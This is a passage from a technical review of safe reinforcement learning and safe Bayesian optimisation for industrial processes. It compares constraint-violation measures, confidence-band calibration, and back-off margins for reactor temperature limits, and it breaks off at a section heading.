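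A constant bound on violation can still be enormous. In the media buffer with $\delta=5\%$, the first margin is about 280,000, while the limit is 5. The margin takes about 48 billion episodes to fall to half the safety gap, and the theorem allows for a violation of 5 in each of them. The true violation would probably be far smaller, because such large margins quickly raise the penalty on violations, but the bound is not useful for a run of realistic length.

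### How safe episodes hide unsafe ones

The constant also applies only to net violation. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 5 and a learner runs four policies:

| Episode | Expected cost | Difference from limit | Net violation so far | Positive-part violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | +3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |

If these four episodes repeated forever, the net violation would be bounded by a constant, 3. But the positive-part violation would reach 1,250 after 1,000 episodes, and half of all batches would break the limit. Liu and colleagues describe their algorithm as violating the limit in its initial episodes, but their theorem does not rule out a pattern like this later.

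Later work has removed the cancellation. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved bounds of order $\sqrt K$ on regret and positive-part violation for a method based on Lagrange multipliers. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* answered Efroni and colleagues' question for primal-dual methods. Ordinary primal-dual updates can circle around the solution, so that only the average of the policies converges. The paper adds regularisation, a small extra term that damps the circling, so the current policy itself approaches the best safe one. The resulting algorithm's regret and violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, without cancellation.

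According to *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025), the primal-dual method of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024) reaches order $\sqrt K$ on both measures. An operator who can tolerate small excesses can therefore use an algorithm that needs little computation without settling for a net guarantee.

### Replacing the confidence set with random draws

DOSS's permissible set is a union of many regions, one for each plausible set of limits, and finding the best action in it is NP-hard. A relaxed version solves $(2d)^{m+1}$ convex programmes per round, where $d$ is the number of settings and $m$ is the number of unknown limits. That is 16 programmes with two settings and one limit, but about 3.6 trillion with nine of each.

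Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling (COLTS), by Gangrade and Saligrama, avoids the search. Thompson sampling means drawing one plausible model at random and playing the action that is best under it. In each round COLTS draws a random vector $\zeta$ and shifts all its estimates with it:

$$\tilde\theta_t=\hat\theta_t+\beta_tV_t^{-1/2}\zeta,\qquad \tilde\mu_t^{\,i}=\hat\mu_t^{\,i}-\beta_tV_t^{-1/2}\zeta\quad\text{for every limit } i .$$

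The matrix $V_t^{-1/2}$ makes the shift large in directions with little data. COLTS then maximises $\langle x,\tilde\theta_t\rangle$ subject to $\langle x,\tilde\mu_t^{\,i}\rangle\le\tau_i$. This is a linear programme if the available actions have linear bounds.

The main idea is to use the same random vector $\zeta$ for the reward and every limit. If $\zeta$ points in a favourable direction, the best safe action looks at least as rewarding as it really is and appears to meet every limit. With the recommended distribution, each draw has at least about a 28% chance of being favourable, however many limits there are. If the reward and nine limits each had an independent draw with a 28% chance, all ten would be favourable only about three times in a million.

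A perturbed programme may have no solution, or its solution may be unsafe. The researchers deal with this in three ways, depending on what the operators know:

- **S-COLTS** needs a safe starting action. Once it has estimated the safety gap, it solves the perturbed programme and moves the solution back towards the safe action, much as ROFUL does. It has zero violation with high probability.
- **E-COLTS** needs only the existence of an action strictly within every limit. It regularly plays a fixed set of widely spaced actions, which may be unsafe, so that every direction gets some data. Its regret bound automatically uses whichever strictly safe action gives the best result. But the bound also has a term that grows with the inverse fourth power of that action's gap, so halving the gap makes the term 16 times as large.
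- **R-COLTS** needs only the existence of a safe action, even one exactly on the limit. It makes several draws per round and keeps the one whose programme promises the highest reward, so at least one draw is almost certain to be favourable. With $\delta=1\%$, it makes about 95 draws in round 10,000.

The table compares these with the earlier methods, omitting logarithms and terms that do not grow with $T$. The safe starting action has $q=1+(r(x^*)-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$, and $q_{\min}$ is the lowest such value among all strictly safe actions.

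| Method | Known in advance | Regret | Positive-part violation | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic-pessimistic | A safe action | $q\,d\sqrt T$ | 0 | NP-hard |
| The same, relaxed | A safe action | $q\sqrt{d^3T}$ | 0 | $2d$ conic programmes |
| S-COLTS | A safe action | $q\sqrt{d^3T}$ | 0 | One linear programme |
| DOSS | A safe action exists | $d\sqrt T$ | $d\sqrt T$ | NP-hard |
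| E-COLTS | A strictly safe action exists | $q_{\min}\sqrt{d^3T}$ | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | One linear programme |
| R-COLTS | A safe action exists | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | About $\log t$ linear programmes |

The pessimistic test requires conic programmes because the half-width of the band is a curved function of the action. Gangrade and Saligrama say that such programmes can easily take ten times as long as linear ones. Sampling adds a factor of $\sqrt d$ to the regret (3 for nine settings), but so does every other known efficient method for linear bandits.

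On a problem with nine settings and nine unknown limits, neither S-COLTS nor Safe-LTS, which samples the reward but still solves a conic programme, broke a limit in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret and was 5.2 times faster. The extra speed hardly matters for a plant, since S-COLTS took about 0.2 milliseconds per round and Safe-LTS about 1.2. It matters more for soft limits, where about 95 linear programmes replace trillions of convex ones.

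The simulations of the soft variants are less reassuring. On the same problem, with one draw per round and no forced exploration, the median regret was about 600 after 50,000 rounds, but the violation was about 3,300, an average excess of about 0.07 per round over a limit of 0.27. The researchers drew $\zeta$ with length 0.5 instead of the 5.2 that the theorem requires, so the results provide little evidence about the guarantee.

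R-COLTS is also more practical when conditions vary. If the quality of a plant's feedstock changes, for example, the effect of each setting may change too. S-COLTS would then need a known action that is safe for every feedstock, or a known safety gap for each one. R-COLTS needs neither, and Gangrade and Saligrama say its bounds still hold with only cosmetic changes to the proof.

### When the limit itself is uncertain

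So far the learner has known the limit $\tau$, but some limits may be unknown, such as the temperature at which a product starts to discolour. Zuo and He study a CMDP in which the learner also gets noisy readings of the limit. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the readings from the most recent fraction $\gamma$ of episodes and puts a band around that average. This window grows over time, so the estimate improves while old readings drop out.

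SPOT then adjusts a policy and a penalty weight on constraint violations, as in Efroni and colleagues' primal-dual method. The pessimistic version uses the strictest limit in the band, the optimistic version uses the loosest, and the operators can choose a value in between. Both versions have regret and violation of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, the same order as with a known limit.

Even the pessimistic version does not guarantee zero violation. It uses a cautious estimate of the limit but still an optimistic estimate of each policy's cost, and the theorem covers only net violation. The band also narrows slowly. In a problem the size of the media buffer, with 10,000 episodes and $\delta=5\%$, the learner would need about 29,000 readings for the same state, action and step to estimate the limit there to within 0.5, which is more than the run could supply.

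Zuo and He motivate SPOT partly with limits that change over time, but the width of their band depends only on the number of readings, so it doesn't allow for drift. If a catalyst ages and its temperature limit falls steadily, an average over past episodes will be higher than the current limit.

### Which limits can be soft?

*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022), an earlier version of the DOSS paper, gives two reasons for treating some limits as soft. First, harm often increases gradually beyond a limit, and engineers often choose components with wide factors of safety. Second, a limit on a mean already allows individual readings to exceed it, so a slightly higher mean changes the total harm only a little. The paper argues that if small violations are acceptable, a cautious learner gives up reward unnecessarily.

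Net violation is the right measure for average energy use, because a batch that uses 2% more energy than the limit costs slightly more money and a batch that uses 2% less makes up for it. It is also the right measure for impurities if the batches are blended in one tank before sale.

Positive-part violation is the better measure when each step over the limit does harm that staying under it later cannot undo. For example, a catalyst may age a little faster above 180 °C, and running at 175 °C the next day will not restore it. DOSS or R-COLTS could be acceptable in such cases, as long as the highest setting available to the learner is not dangerous.

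Neither measure suits a relief valve or a reaction that can run away. A total positive-part violation of 100 °C could mean 100 batches each 1 °C too hot, or one batch 100 °C too hot. These are equal under the bounds. An optimistic learner's largest excess is also likely to come early, when it knows least. A wide factor of safety is a weak reason to use soft limits here, because engineers include it to cover faults and errors unrelated to learning.

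Many plants have limits of both kinds. Because the learner estimates each cost separately, it could apply the optimistic test to energy and the pessimistic test to pressure. The starting action would then need to be strictly safe only for pressure. The theorems for DOSS and COLTS treat all unknown limits alike, so this combination would need its own regret proof.

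## How wide must the uncertainty band be for the safety promise to hold?

A zero-violation guarantee holds only while the cost band contains the true cost. If the band is too narrow, the learner may certify unsafe actions. If it is too wide, the learner cannot try anything new. For a cost curve $c$ with estimate $\mu_t$ and uncertainty $\sigma_t$, the condition is

$$\mathbb P\bigl[\,|c(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\,\bigr]\ge 1-\delta .$$

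A band that meets this condition is calibrated in the sense that safe exploration needs. The plant is fixed, so the probability is over the noise alone. If the operators repeated the whole run many times with fresh noise, the band would contain the true cost at every setting in every round in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the runs.

People usually check a statistical model with a weaker test, which counts how many held-out data points fall inside the band. A band that misses the true cost at 2 of 200 settings has 99% coverage by this test, but it has failed the condition above in that run.

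The two standards can be far apart. If the model is right, a multiplier of 2 covers the true value at any one setting about 95% of the time. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, generated 100 random curves, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the whole curve lay inside a band with this multiplier. On average, the curve left the band somewhere in 27% of the data sets, and the rate varied enormously between curves. (As the paper describes the test, the readings came from only a quarter of the range, so the check included settings a long way from any data.)

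### Why the learner finds the weak spots

Checking the band at random test points can understate the risk, because the learner uses the band to choose its actions. Suppose 50 settings of a reactor are too hot, and at each one there is a 1% chance that the upper edge of the band is below the true temperature. A random check would be unlikely to reveal these errors. The learner certifies every setting where the upper edge is within the limit, so a setting that is too hot can pass only if the band is wrong there. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one such setting passes can be as high as $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40%.

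Optimism about reward makes the learner more likely to try a wrongly certified setting. Hotter settings often earn more, so that setting may well have the highest score. In practice, errors at neighbouring settings tend to occur together, which lowers the 40%. But the learner repeats its search after every reading, and each new estimate is another chance for an error.

Past readings give little warning of danger because they come from settings the learner had already certified, where it has the most data, while the danger is at the edge of the certified set.

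### A smaller failure probability is cheap, but more noise is not

The linear formula for the multiplier shows which inputs matter most. Take two features, 99 earlier readings, and $R=S=L=\lambda=1$:

| Failure probability $\delta$ | Noise bound $R$ | Multiplier $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 8.8 |

Reducing the failure probability $\delta$ by a factor of 50 widens the band by less than 20%, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm and a square root. Doubling the noise bound widens it by 80%. To reach 8.8 by changing $\delta$ alone, the operators would have to set $\delta$ to about six in a trillion.

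If the true noise level is 2 and the operators enter 1, they get a band of 4.9 when they need 8.8, and asking for more confidence will not make up for the mistake. Solving the formula for the failure probability of a 4.9 band at the true noise level gives a number above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that band.

The same pattern holds for curves. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) derives a multiplier that depends on the readings actually taken instead of the most informative readings possible. In tests with 50 readings, the multiplier rose only from 4.20 to 4.88 as $\delta$ fell from 10% to 0.01%. The tests drew 10,000 data sets for each of 50 curves, and the band contained the entire curve every time.

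### Narrower bands from the same data

Some of the width comes from the proof rather than the plant. The 4.9 in the table is the sum of 3.9 for noise and 1 for the bound $S$ on the true coefficients. Simpson, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification*, prove that the sum can be replaced by the square root of the sum of the two terms' squares, which gives $\sqrt{3.9^2+1^2}=4.0$. The guarantee still covers all rounds. The saving is largest, at 29%, when the two terms are equal.

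In the reactor with one setting, the multiplier after four readings at $x=1$ also falls from 4.9 to 4.0. This lets the learner certify settings up to 1.43 instead of 1.34 if the estimated slope equals the true 5 °C per unit.

Simpson and colleagues also give a version that does not need $S$. The user instead guesses how much data the learner will collect, and a poor guess widens the band but does not invalidate it. With a guess of $V=4$, the reactor's multiplier after those four readings is 4.45. The learner would still need its bound on the slope to justify the first step to $x=1$.

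Known limits on the coefficients can sharpen the estimate too. *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl, 2026) shows that the new bound still holds if the learner considers only values already known to be possible, such as slopes between 0 and 10 °C per unit. The paper uses the resulting confidence set for optimism about the objective, but the same set could be used for the constraints.

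These results all assume that the noise averages zero and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of known width. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) gives confidence sets, again valid in all rounds, for noise that breaks the second condition. *Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Ridge Regression with PAC Bounds* (Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2026) assumes only that the noise is independent and symmetric about zero. But according to Simpson and colleagues, the standard method of this kind requires inputs that do not depend on the noise, whereas a learner's actions do depend on it.

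A tighter formula for the band does not help if the plant does not follow the model. Suppose the reactor's mean temperature is really $170+5x+x^2$, and the learner fits a straight line. Readings at $x=1$ average 176 °C, so the estimated slope is 6. More readings at $x=1$ narrow the band around this line without correcting the line itself, and with enough of them the learner certifies settings up to almost $10/6=1.67$. The true mean there is 181.1 °C, above the limit of 180 °C.

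### What happens when researchers set the multiplier by hand

A Gaussian process can follow such a curve, but researchers usually set the band's multiplier by hand because the theoretical one is so large. A 2016 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues on tuning a quadrotor's controller used 2, GoSafe used 3, and a later robotics paper used 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of the safe Bayesian optimisation method SafeOpt or its variants that had used a multiplier from a theorem.

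They acknowledge that these choices have worked on real robots. But they object that users cannot tune the multiplier by trial and error, because it is the safety mechanism and even the first trial has to be safe.

They measured the consequences on 100 random curves with a norm of 10, where the norm measures how tall and rough a curve is. Each method made 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each curve. Final reward is on a scale where 0 is the safety limit and 100 is the highest point of the curve:

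| How the learner certifies settings | Runs with a violation | The same, for the worst curve | Runs that never started | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 88.8 |
| Theorem, with the norm set at 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 88.8 |
| Theorem, with the correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5 |
| Theorem, with the norm set at 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7 |
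| Slope and noise bounds only | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9 |

The theorem's multiplier is the norm plus an allowance for noise, which puts it above 10 here. A multiplier set by hand to 2, less than a fifth of that, still kept 96% of runs safe, which helps explain why such choices look fine in practice. But the 96% is an average over 100 curves, and an operator has only one plant and cannot tell beforehand whether it resembles the curve where 29% of runs went wrong.

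The theorem's multiplier was conservative. With the correct norm, there were no violations in a million runs, although the chosen $\delta$ of 1% allowed about 10,000 unsafe runs. But nearly a third of the runs never started, presumably because the band was too wide to certify anything new. Doubling the norm raised that share to two thirds, so a user who is unsure of the norm cannot simply enter a very large one.

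Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot at present derive a reliable bound on the function's norm from the knowledge they usually have. For example, an engineer may know how fast a temperature can rise with feed rate, but not the norm of the temperature curve in a function space.

### Certifying from a slope bound

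The last row of the table belongs to LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which Fiedler and colleagues designed around knowledge that engineers are more likely to have. It certifies settings in the same way as the automotive method described earlier. A reading $y$ at one setting certifies any other setting at distance $D$ if

$$y+E+L\,D\le\tau ,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible error of a reading and $L$ is the steepest possible slope. If both bounds are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty and not just with high probability. Because the multiplier does not affect safety here, LoSBO could use a value of 2 in these tests, and it had the best final reward.

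If $E$ equals the largest error, the learner may try a setting whose true temperature is just within the limit but whose reading is above it, which could trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Setting $E$ to twice the largest error avoids these false alarms, and Fiedler and colleagues did this in their experiments.

The comparison somewhat favors LoSBO. The researchers set its slope bound 10% above the steepest slope of the true curve, which no operator would know. At a plant, the bound might come from physics or a detailed simulation. Operators couldn't estimate it from readings instead, because those readings would already have to be safe.

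The noise must also never exceed the assumed bound $E$. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and $E$ is set to 3 °C. Only about one reading in 740 is more than 3 °C too low, but the chance of getting at least one in 500 readings is about half. A single such reading from a setting near the limit may lead LoSBO to certify a setting that is too hot, and LoSBO never withdraws a certificate.

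There is no proof that LoSBO explores well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some cases, although they found none in their experiments.

### When the kernel itself is wrong

Methods that rely on the Gaussian process for safety need the right kernel as well as the right norm. The most important part of the kernel is usually its length scale, and users often choose the scale that best fits the data. With few readings, short and long scales can fit almost equally well, and a scale that is too long makes the band too narrow between and beyond the readings.

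In their 2021 tests, Fiedler and colleagues generated curves with a length scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a scale of 0.5. They then counted the curves that left the band more often than the chosen $\delta$ allows:

| Failure probability $\delta$ | Average multiplier | Curves that broke the promise, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.88 | 2 |
| 1% | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 4.64 | 13 |

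Requiring a higher confidence level widened the band slightly, but the promised failure rate fell much faster than the real one. The multipliers were also slightly smaller than those for the correct kernel, so the user could not have detected the problem from the output.

The 2024 paper found actual safety violations from the same kind of mistake. With a length scale four times too long, SafeOpt broke the limit in roughly one run in ten. (The paper gives 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst curve, which cannot both be right.)

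A length scale that is too short is safer than one that is too long. The kernel can then still describe the true curve, and in the 2021 tests the band always contained it. The paper states that the guarantee holds unchanged in this case, but the user has to choose the norm bound for the kernel actually in use, because the same curve can have a larger norm under a shorter length scale. With one setting, the norm increases by up to a factor of 1.6 when the scale falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

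Fiedler and colleagues also derived a wider band that allows for a wrong kernel. It contained every curve in every data set. But the curves stay between −2 and 2, and the band's average width was about 95, which is too wide for any learner to certify anything as safe.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, let the data narrow down the length scale. They assume that nature drew the curve at random from a Gaussian process, and its length scale from a known prior distribution. The method then works in three steps:

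1. Use the readings to find a range, from $\ell_{\min}$ to $\ell_{\max}$, that contains the length scale with high probability.
2. Calculate the uncertainty with the shortest scale in that range.
3. Enlarge the multiplier to cover every scale in the range. With one setting, the ordinary multiplier $\beta$ becomes
$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell_{\max}}{\ell_{\min}}}\,\Bigl(\beta+\frac{2\|y\|}{\sigma_n}\Bigr),$$
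where $\|y\|$ is the length of the vector of readings and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The third step widens the band the most. With a range of 1 to 4 and ten readings, each about five standard deviations of noise from zero, an ordinary multiplier of 3 becomes about 69.

Capone and colleagues considered such values impractical. In their experiments, they kept the first two steps but set the multiplier by hand to about 1.4. (Their papers usually report this as $\beta=2$, where the multiplier is $\sqrt{\beta}$.) If the model is correct, about 16% of test points should fall outside a band of that width.

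On robot-arm data with 850 training points, their band missed 8% of the test points, while an ordinary Gaussian process with the best-fitting length scale missed 98%. On Boston house prices, their band missed 19% with 50 training points and 35% with 450, while the ordinary process missed 41% and 48%. The shorter length scale helped a great deal, but the house-price results are poor even by the weaker standard of average coverage. The theorem does not apply to any of these results because the researchers did not use its multiplier.

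Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm instead and take the length scale as given. *PACSBO* (2024) warns that the norm of the fitted curve, the obvious estimate, is too optimistic. The fitted curve smooths over variation between readings, so its norm is usually lower than the true one.

Tokmak and colleagues therefore generate 1,000 random curves that agree with the readings but behave differently elsewhere. They rank the curves by norm and choose a value near the top as their estimate. With their settings, the theory allows them to discard just under 80 of the largest norms. As readings accumulate, the random curves vary less and the estimate becomes tighter. A neural network can raise the estimate, but the guarantee does not depend on the network.

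In a test on 200 artificial curves with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm only twice, although its guarantee allowed a 10% chance of underestimating. However, the test curves came from the same kernel that the method used. The user also chooses how large the random bumps in the generated curves can be, and if the real plant is rougher than any curve the method can generate, the estimate will be too low.

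### Allowing a fixed rate of violations

All these methods assume something about how the cost changes between settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops that assumption but makes a weaker safety promise. Its method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the share of unsafe trials below a chosen rate $\alpha$, whatever the shape of the cost curve.

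It does this by adjusting the multiplier after every trial. The learner keeps a running score $e_t$, which it updates by

$$e_{t+1}=e_t+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-a) ,$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the trial broke the limit and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments, and $a$ is usually slightly below the target rate $\alpha$. A higher score means a larger multiplier. When $e_t$ reaches 1, the multiplier is infinite and the learner may use only its safe starting actions, which cannot add another violation. The score therefore cannot rise much above 1, and this limits the number of violations.

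Suppose the plan is 100 trials with a target of 10%, $\eta=1$, and a starting score of 0.9. Then $a$ is about 0.09 and the first multiplier is 1.6. If the first trial breaks the limit, the score rises to 1.81, and the learner must spend the next ten trials on its starting actions. If instead the first ten trials are safe, the score and the multiplier both fall almost to zero, and the learner then treats its best estimate of the cost as exact.

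A learner that controls its violation rate can still violate the constraint. After a long safe record, it keeps lowering the multiplier, and so becomes less cautious, until a violation occurs. A SafeOpt learner with a valid band is not allowed later violations in return for a safe record.

The same percentage also means different things under the two guarantees. If 1,000 plants each run 100 trials, $\delta=5\%$ means that at most about 50 plants should have any unsafe trials, while $\alpha=5\%$ allows five unsafe trials at every plant. A trial 1 °C over the limit also adds as much to the unsafe-trial rate as one 50 °C over.

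The basic version of SAFE-BOCP needs exact readings of the cost because it must identify which trials were unsafe. A second version works with noisy readings, given a known bound on how often large errors occur, and keeps the rate of unsafe trials below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It therefore again requires an assumption about the noise, but still none about the curve.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests drug candidates and wants to limit how many have side effects. In a plant, the method could suit a limit on product quality, where operators can discard a bad batch, but it would not suit a pressure limit where one large violation could burst a vessel.

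### Does the reward band have to be equally reliable?

The reward band does not need to be wide for safety, because it does not determine which settings the learner may try. LoSBO's results suggest that a narrow reward band can help in short runs. LoSBO used a multiplier of 2, far below the theoretical value, and still finished with more reward than SafeOpt with the correct norm. Some of that advantage must come from LoSBO's different safety test, which let almost every run get started.

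Lowering a band's failure probability widens the band only slightly, so it makes sense to give the cost band a smaller share of the total failure probability than the reward band. In the two-feature example with a total of 5%, an even split gives both bands a multiplier of 5.1. If cost gets 0.1% and reward gets 4.9%, the multipliers are 5.8 for cost and 4.9 for reward. The cost band is then 25 times less likely to fail than under the even split, but only 14% wider.

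The regret proof does link the two bands, because the usual factor for LC-LUCB's enlarged reward bonus assumes that both have the same width. If the cost band is $k$ times as wide as the reward band, the same argument requires

$$\alpha_r\ge 1+\frac{2k\,(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0}.$$

With $r_0=0.5$ and a safety gap of 0.1, doubling only the cost band raises the factor from 11 to 21. An operator who widens the cost band for extra safety should therefore raise the reward bonus too. Otherwise, the learner may end up with a worse setting than it could safely reach.

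## What margin does a temperature or pressure limit need?

A valid confidence band keeps a reactor's mean temperature within its limit, but a trip, which shuts the plant down automatically, responds to the current temperature, and a relief valve opens at the actual pressure. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), process plants typically need their limits to hold at every time step, during and after learning. A learner that controls the mean must therefore keep it below the limit by a margin that engineers call the back-off.

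### The parts of a back-off

Five things can put the actual temperature above the learner's estimate of the mean. The simplest back-off adds up an allowance for each:

$$b=\beta\sigma+zs+o+e+d .$$

- $\beta\sigma$ is the half-width of the band on the mean.
- $zs$ covers run-to-run scatter. $s$ is its standard deviation, and $z$ depends on how rare an exceedance must be.
- $o$ is the overshoot, the amount by which the temperature passes its final value before it settles.
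- $e$ is the most by which the thermometer can read low.
- $d$ is the most by which the mean can have risen since the learner collected its data.

The learner certifies a setting only if its estimated mean plus $b$ is within the limit.

Suppose the reactor with the 180 °C limit runs once a day at a fixed setting, and its settled temperature varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The temperature overshoots by up to 1 °C at the end of each heat-up, the thermometer may read 1 °C low, and fouling of the cooling surface raises the mean temperature by up to 0.05 °C a day. The learner averages its most recent readings and uses a multiplier of 3. The operators accept a 1-in-1,000 chance per run that run-to-run variation exceeds the margin allowed for it.

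| Part of the back-off (°C) | Last 4 readings | Last 20 readings | Last 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the mean | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Run-to-run scatter | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Overshoot | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sensor error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drift | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.0 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Only the first part of the margin shrinks with more data. Extra readings give a better estimate of the scatter's size but do not reduce the scatter. Averaging does not correct a thermometer that always reads 1 °C low; only calibration does. The drift allowance grows as the averaging period lengthens, because a 100-day average describes the reactor as it was about 50 days ago.

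Overshoot depends on the controller. Adding stability conditions to four standard learning algorithms reduced their overshoot and variability in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (Neto, Capron and colleagues, 2025).

The fixed parts of the margin also make learning harder. If the reactor averages 170 °C today, its safety gap appears to be 10 °C, but scatter, overshoot and sensor error take up 6.6 °C of that, leaving 3.4 °C. On a scale where 100 °C equals 1, this smaller gap raises LC-LUCB's bonus factor from 11 to about 30. A better temperature controller could therefore improve learning more than another hundred readings would.

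Adding the allowances for the mean and the scatter is cautious, because random errors rarely reach their worst values together. *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes* (Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona, 2021) points out that a Gaussian process's usual variance describes the noise-free response, and that predicting the next measurement requires adding the noise variance. With 20 readings, combining the two variances gives a total allowance of 4.7 °C, compared with 5.6 °C from adding the two allowances.

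The smaller figure is right for a single run, but using it for many runs assumes that the error in the mean changes from run to run. If the estimate for a setting is 0.5 °C too low, runs at that setting will average 0.5 °C hotter than predicted. Operators who plan hundreds of runs should keep the error in the mean separate from the run-to-run variation.

Some of the measured scatter may also come from the thermometer. If its noise has a standard deviation of 0.9 °C, the reactor temperature itself has a standard deviation of only 1.2 °C, and the scatter allowance falls from 4.6 to 3.7 °C.

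### How much scatter costs

The 4.6 °C assumes that scatter follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use a rule that needs no such assumption, Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with standard deviation $s$, the chance of exceeding the mean by $zs$ is at most $1/(1+z^2)$. To keep this chance at or below $p$, the learner needs

$$z=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} .$$

With $s=1.5$ °C, the two assumptions give these allowances:

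| Chance of exceedance per run | Normal distribution | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 °C | 6.5 °C |
| 1% | 3.5 °C | 14.9 °C |
| 0.1% | 4.6 °C | 47 °C |

The 47 °C margin guards against a very odd reactor, in which one run in 1,000 is 47 °C above the mean and all the others are 0.05 °C below it. This reactor has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, but operators who recorded 500 runs would have a 61% chance of seeing no hot run, and they would then measure no scatter. Cantelli's inequality requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does require the true standard deviation, which operators may not be able to estimate from ordinary records.

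In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), a learned controller ran a reactor in 15 trials with no penalty for uncertainty. Two runs peaked at 374 to 375 K. In the other 13, the controller raised the coolant to its maximum temperature, where the model had no useful data, and the reactor went into thermal runaway, reaching 553 to 568 K. No margin based on the scatter of the two cooler runs would have covered the other 13. With an uncertainty penalty of three standard deviations, none of the 15 runs failed.

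Petsagkourakis and colleagues warn that engineers often reduce Cantelli's factor by hand because it is so conservative, and that doing so voids the guarantee. They also warn that the factor cannot correct a wrong mean or variance. In their example, a Gaussian process predicted a simple curve so poorly away from its data that even a factor of about 10 did not make it reliable. They therefore also restrict each move to a small region around the current operating point.

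If the allowed chance of exceeding the limit is 5%, not assuming a normal distribution adds 4 °C to the back-off, which would be workable at some plants. If it is 1 in 1,000, the back-off without that assumption is 47 °C, which would rule out most useful settings, so operators will probably use the normal figure. To show directly from records, with 95% confidence, that this smaller back-off keeps exceedances to 1 in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 runs without one. After 500 such runs, they could rule out only rates above 0.6%.

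### From one run to a whole campaign

A chance of 1 in 1,000 per run adds up. Over 500 independent runs, the chance of at least one exceedance is

$$1-0.999^{500}=39\% .$$

Reducing this to 5% requires a chance per run of about 1 in 9,700. If the scatter is normally distributed, the allowance rises from 4.6 to 5.6 °C. Without that assumption, Cantelli's inequality gives an allowance of 148 °C.

The failure probability $\delta$ accumulates differently. It covers the band on the mean in all rounds at once, so it applies once per campaign and not once per run. If the other allowances hold, the chance of any exceedance in $N$ runs is at most

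$$\delta+1-(1-p)^N ,$$

where $p$ is the chance per run from scatter. With $\delta=1\%$, $p=0.1\%$ and 500 runs, this is about 40%. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.1% would only lower it to about 39%, so a small $\delta$ can give a false impression of the risk.

Operators should instead start from the risk they accept for the whole campaign. If that is 5%, they could assign 1% to $\delta$ and 4% to scatter. This allows each run a chance of about 1 in 12,000 of exceeding the limit because of scatter, which requires a scatter allowance of 5.7 °C.

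It makes sense to give $\delta$ the smaller share. Scatter causes isolated hot runs, but if the band misses the true mean, the learner may choose a setting that is too hot and use it every day.

Each new confidence set has its own failure probability $\delta$. If the operators discard the old data every time they replace the catalyst, the chance that at least one band fails in ten campaigns with $\delta=1\%$ is up to 10%.

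These calculations count each run once, so the relevant temperature is the run's peak. A ten-hour run has 600 one-minute readings. If each reading had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the limit, 45% of runs would exceed it at least once. The runs may not be independent either, because hot runs will tend to occur together if several use the same batch of feedstock. The expected number of runs over the limit in 500 is still 0.5, but it becomes more likely that several will exceed it.

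### When the plant drifts

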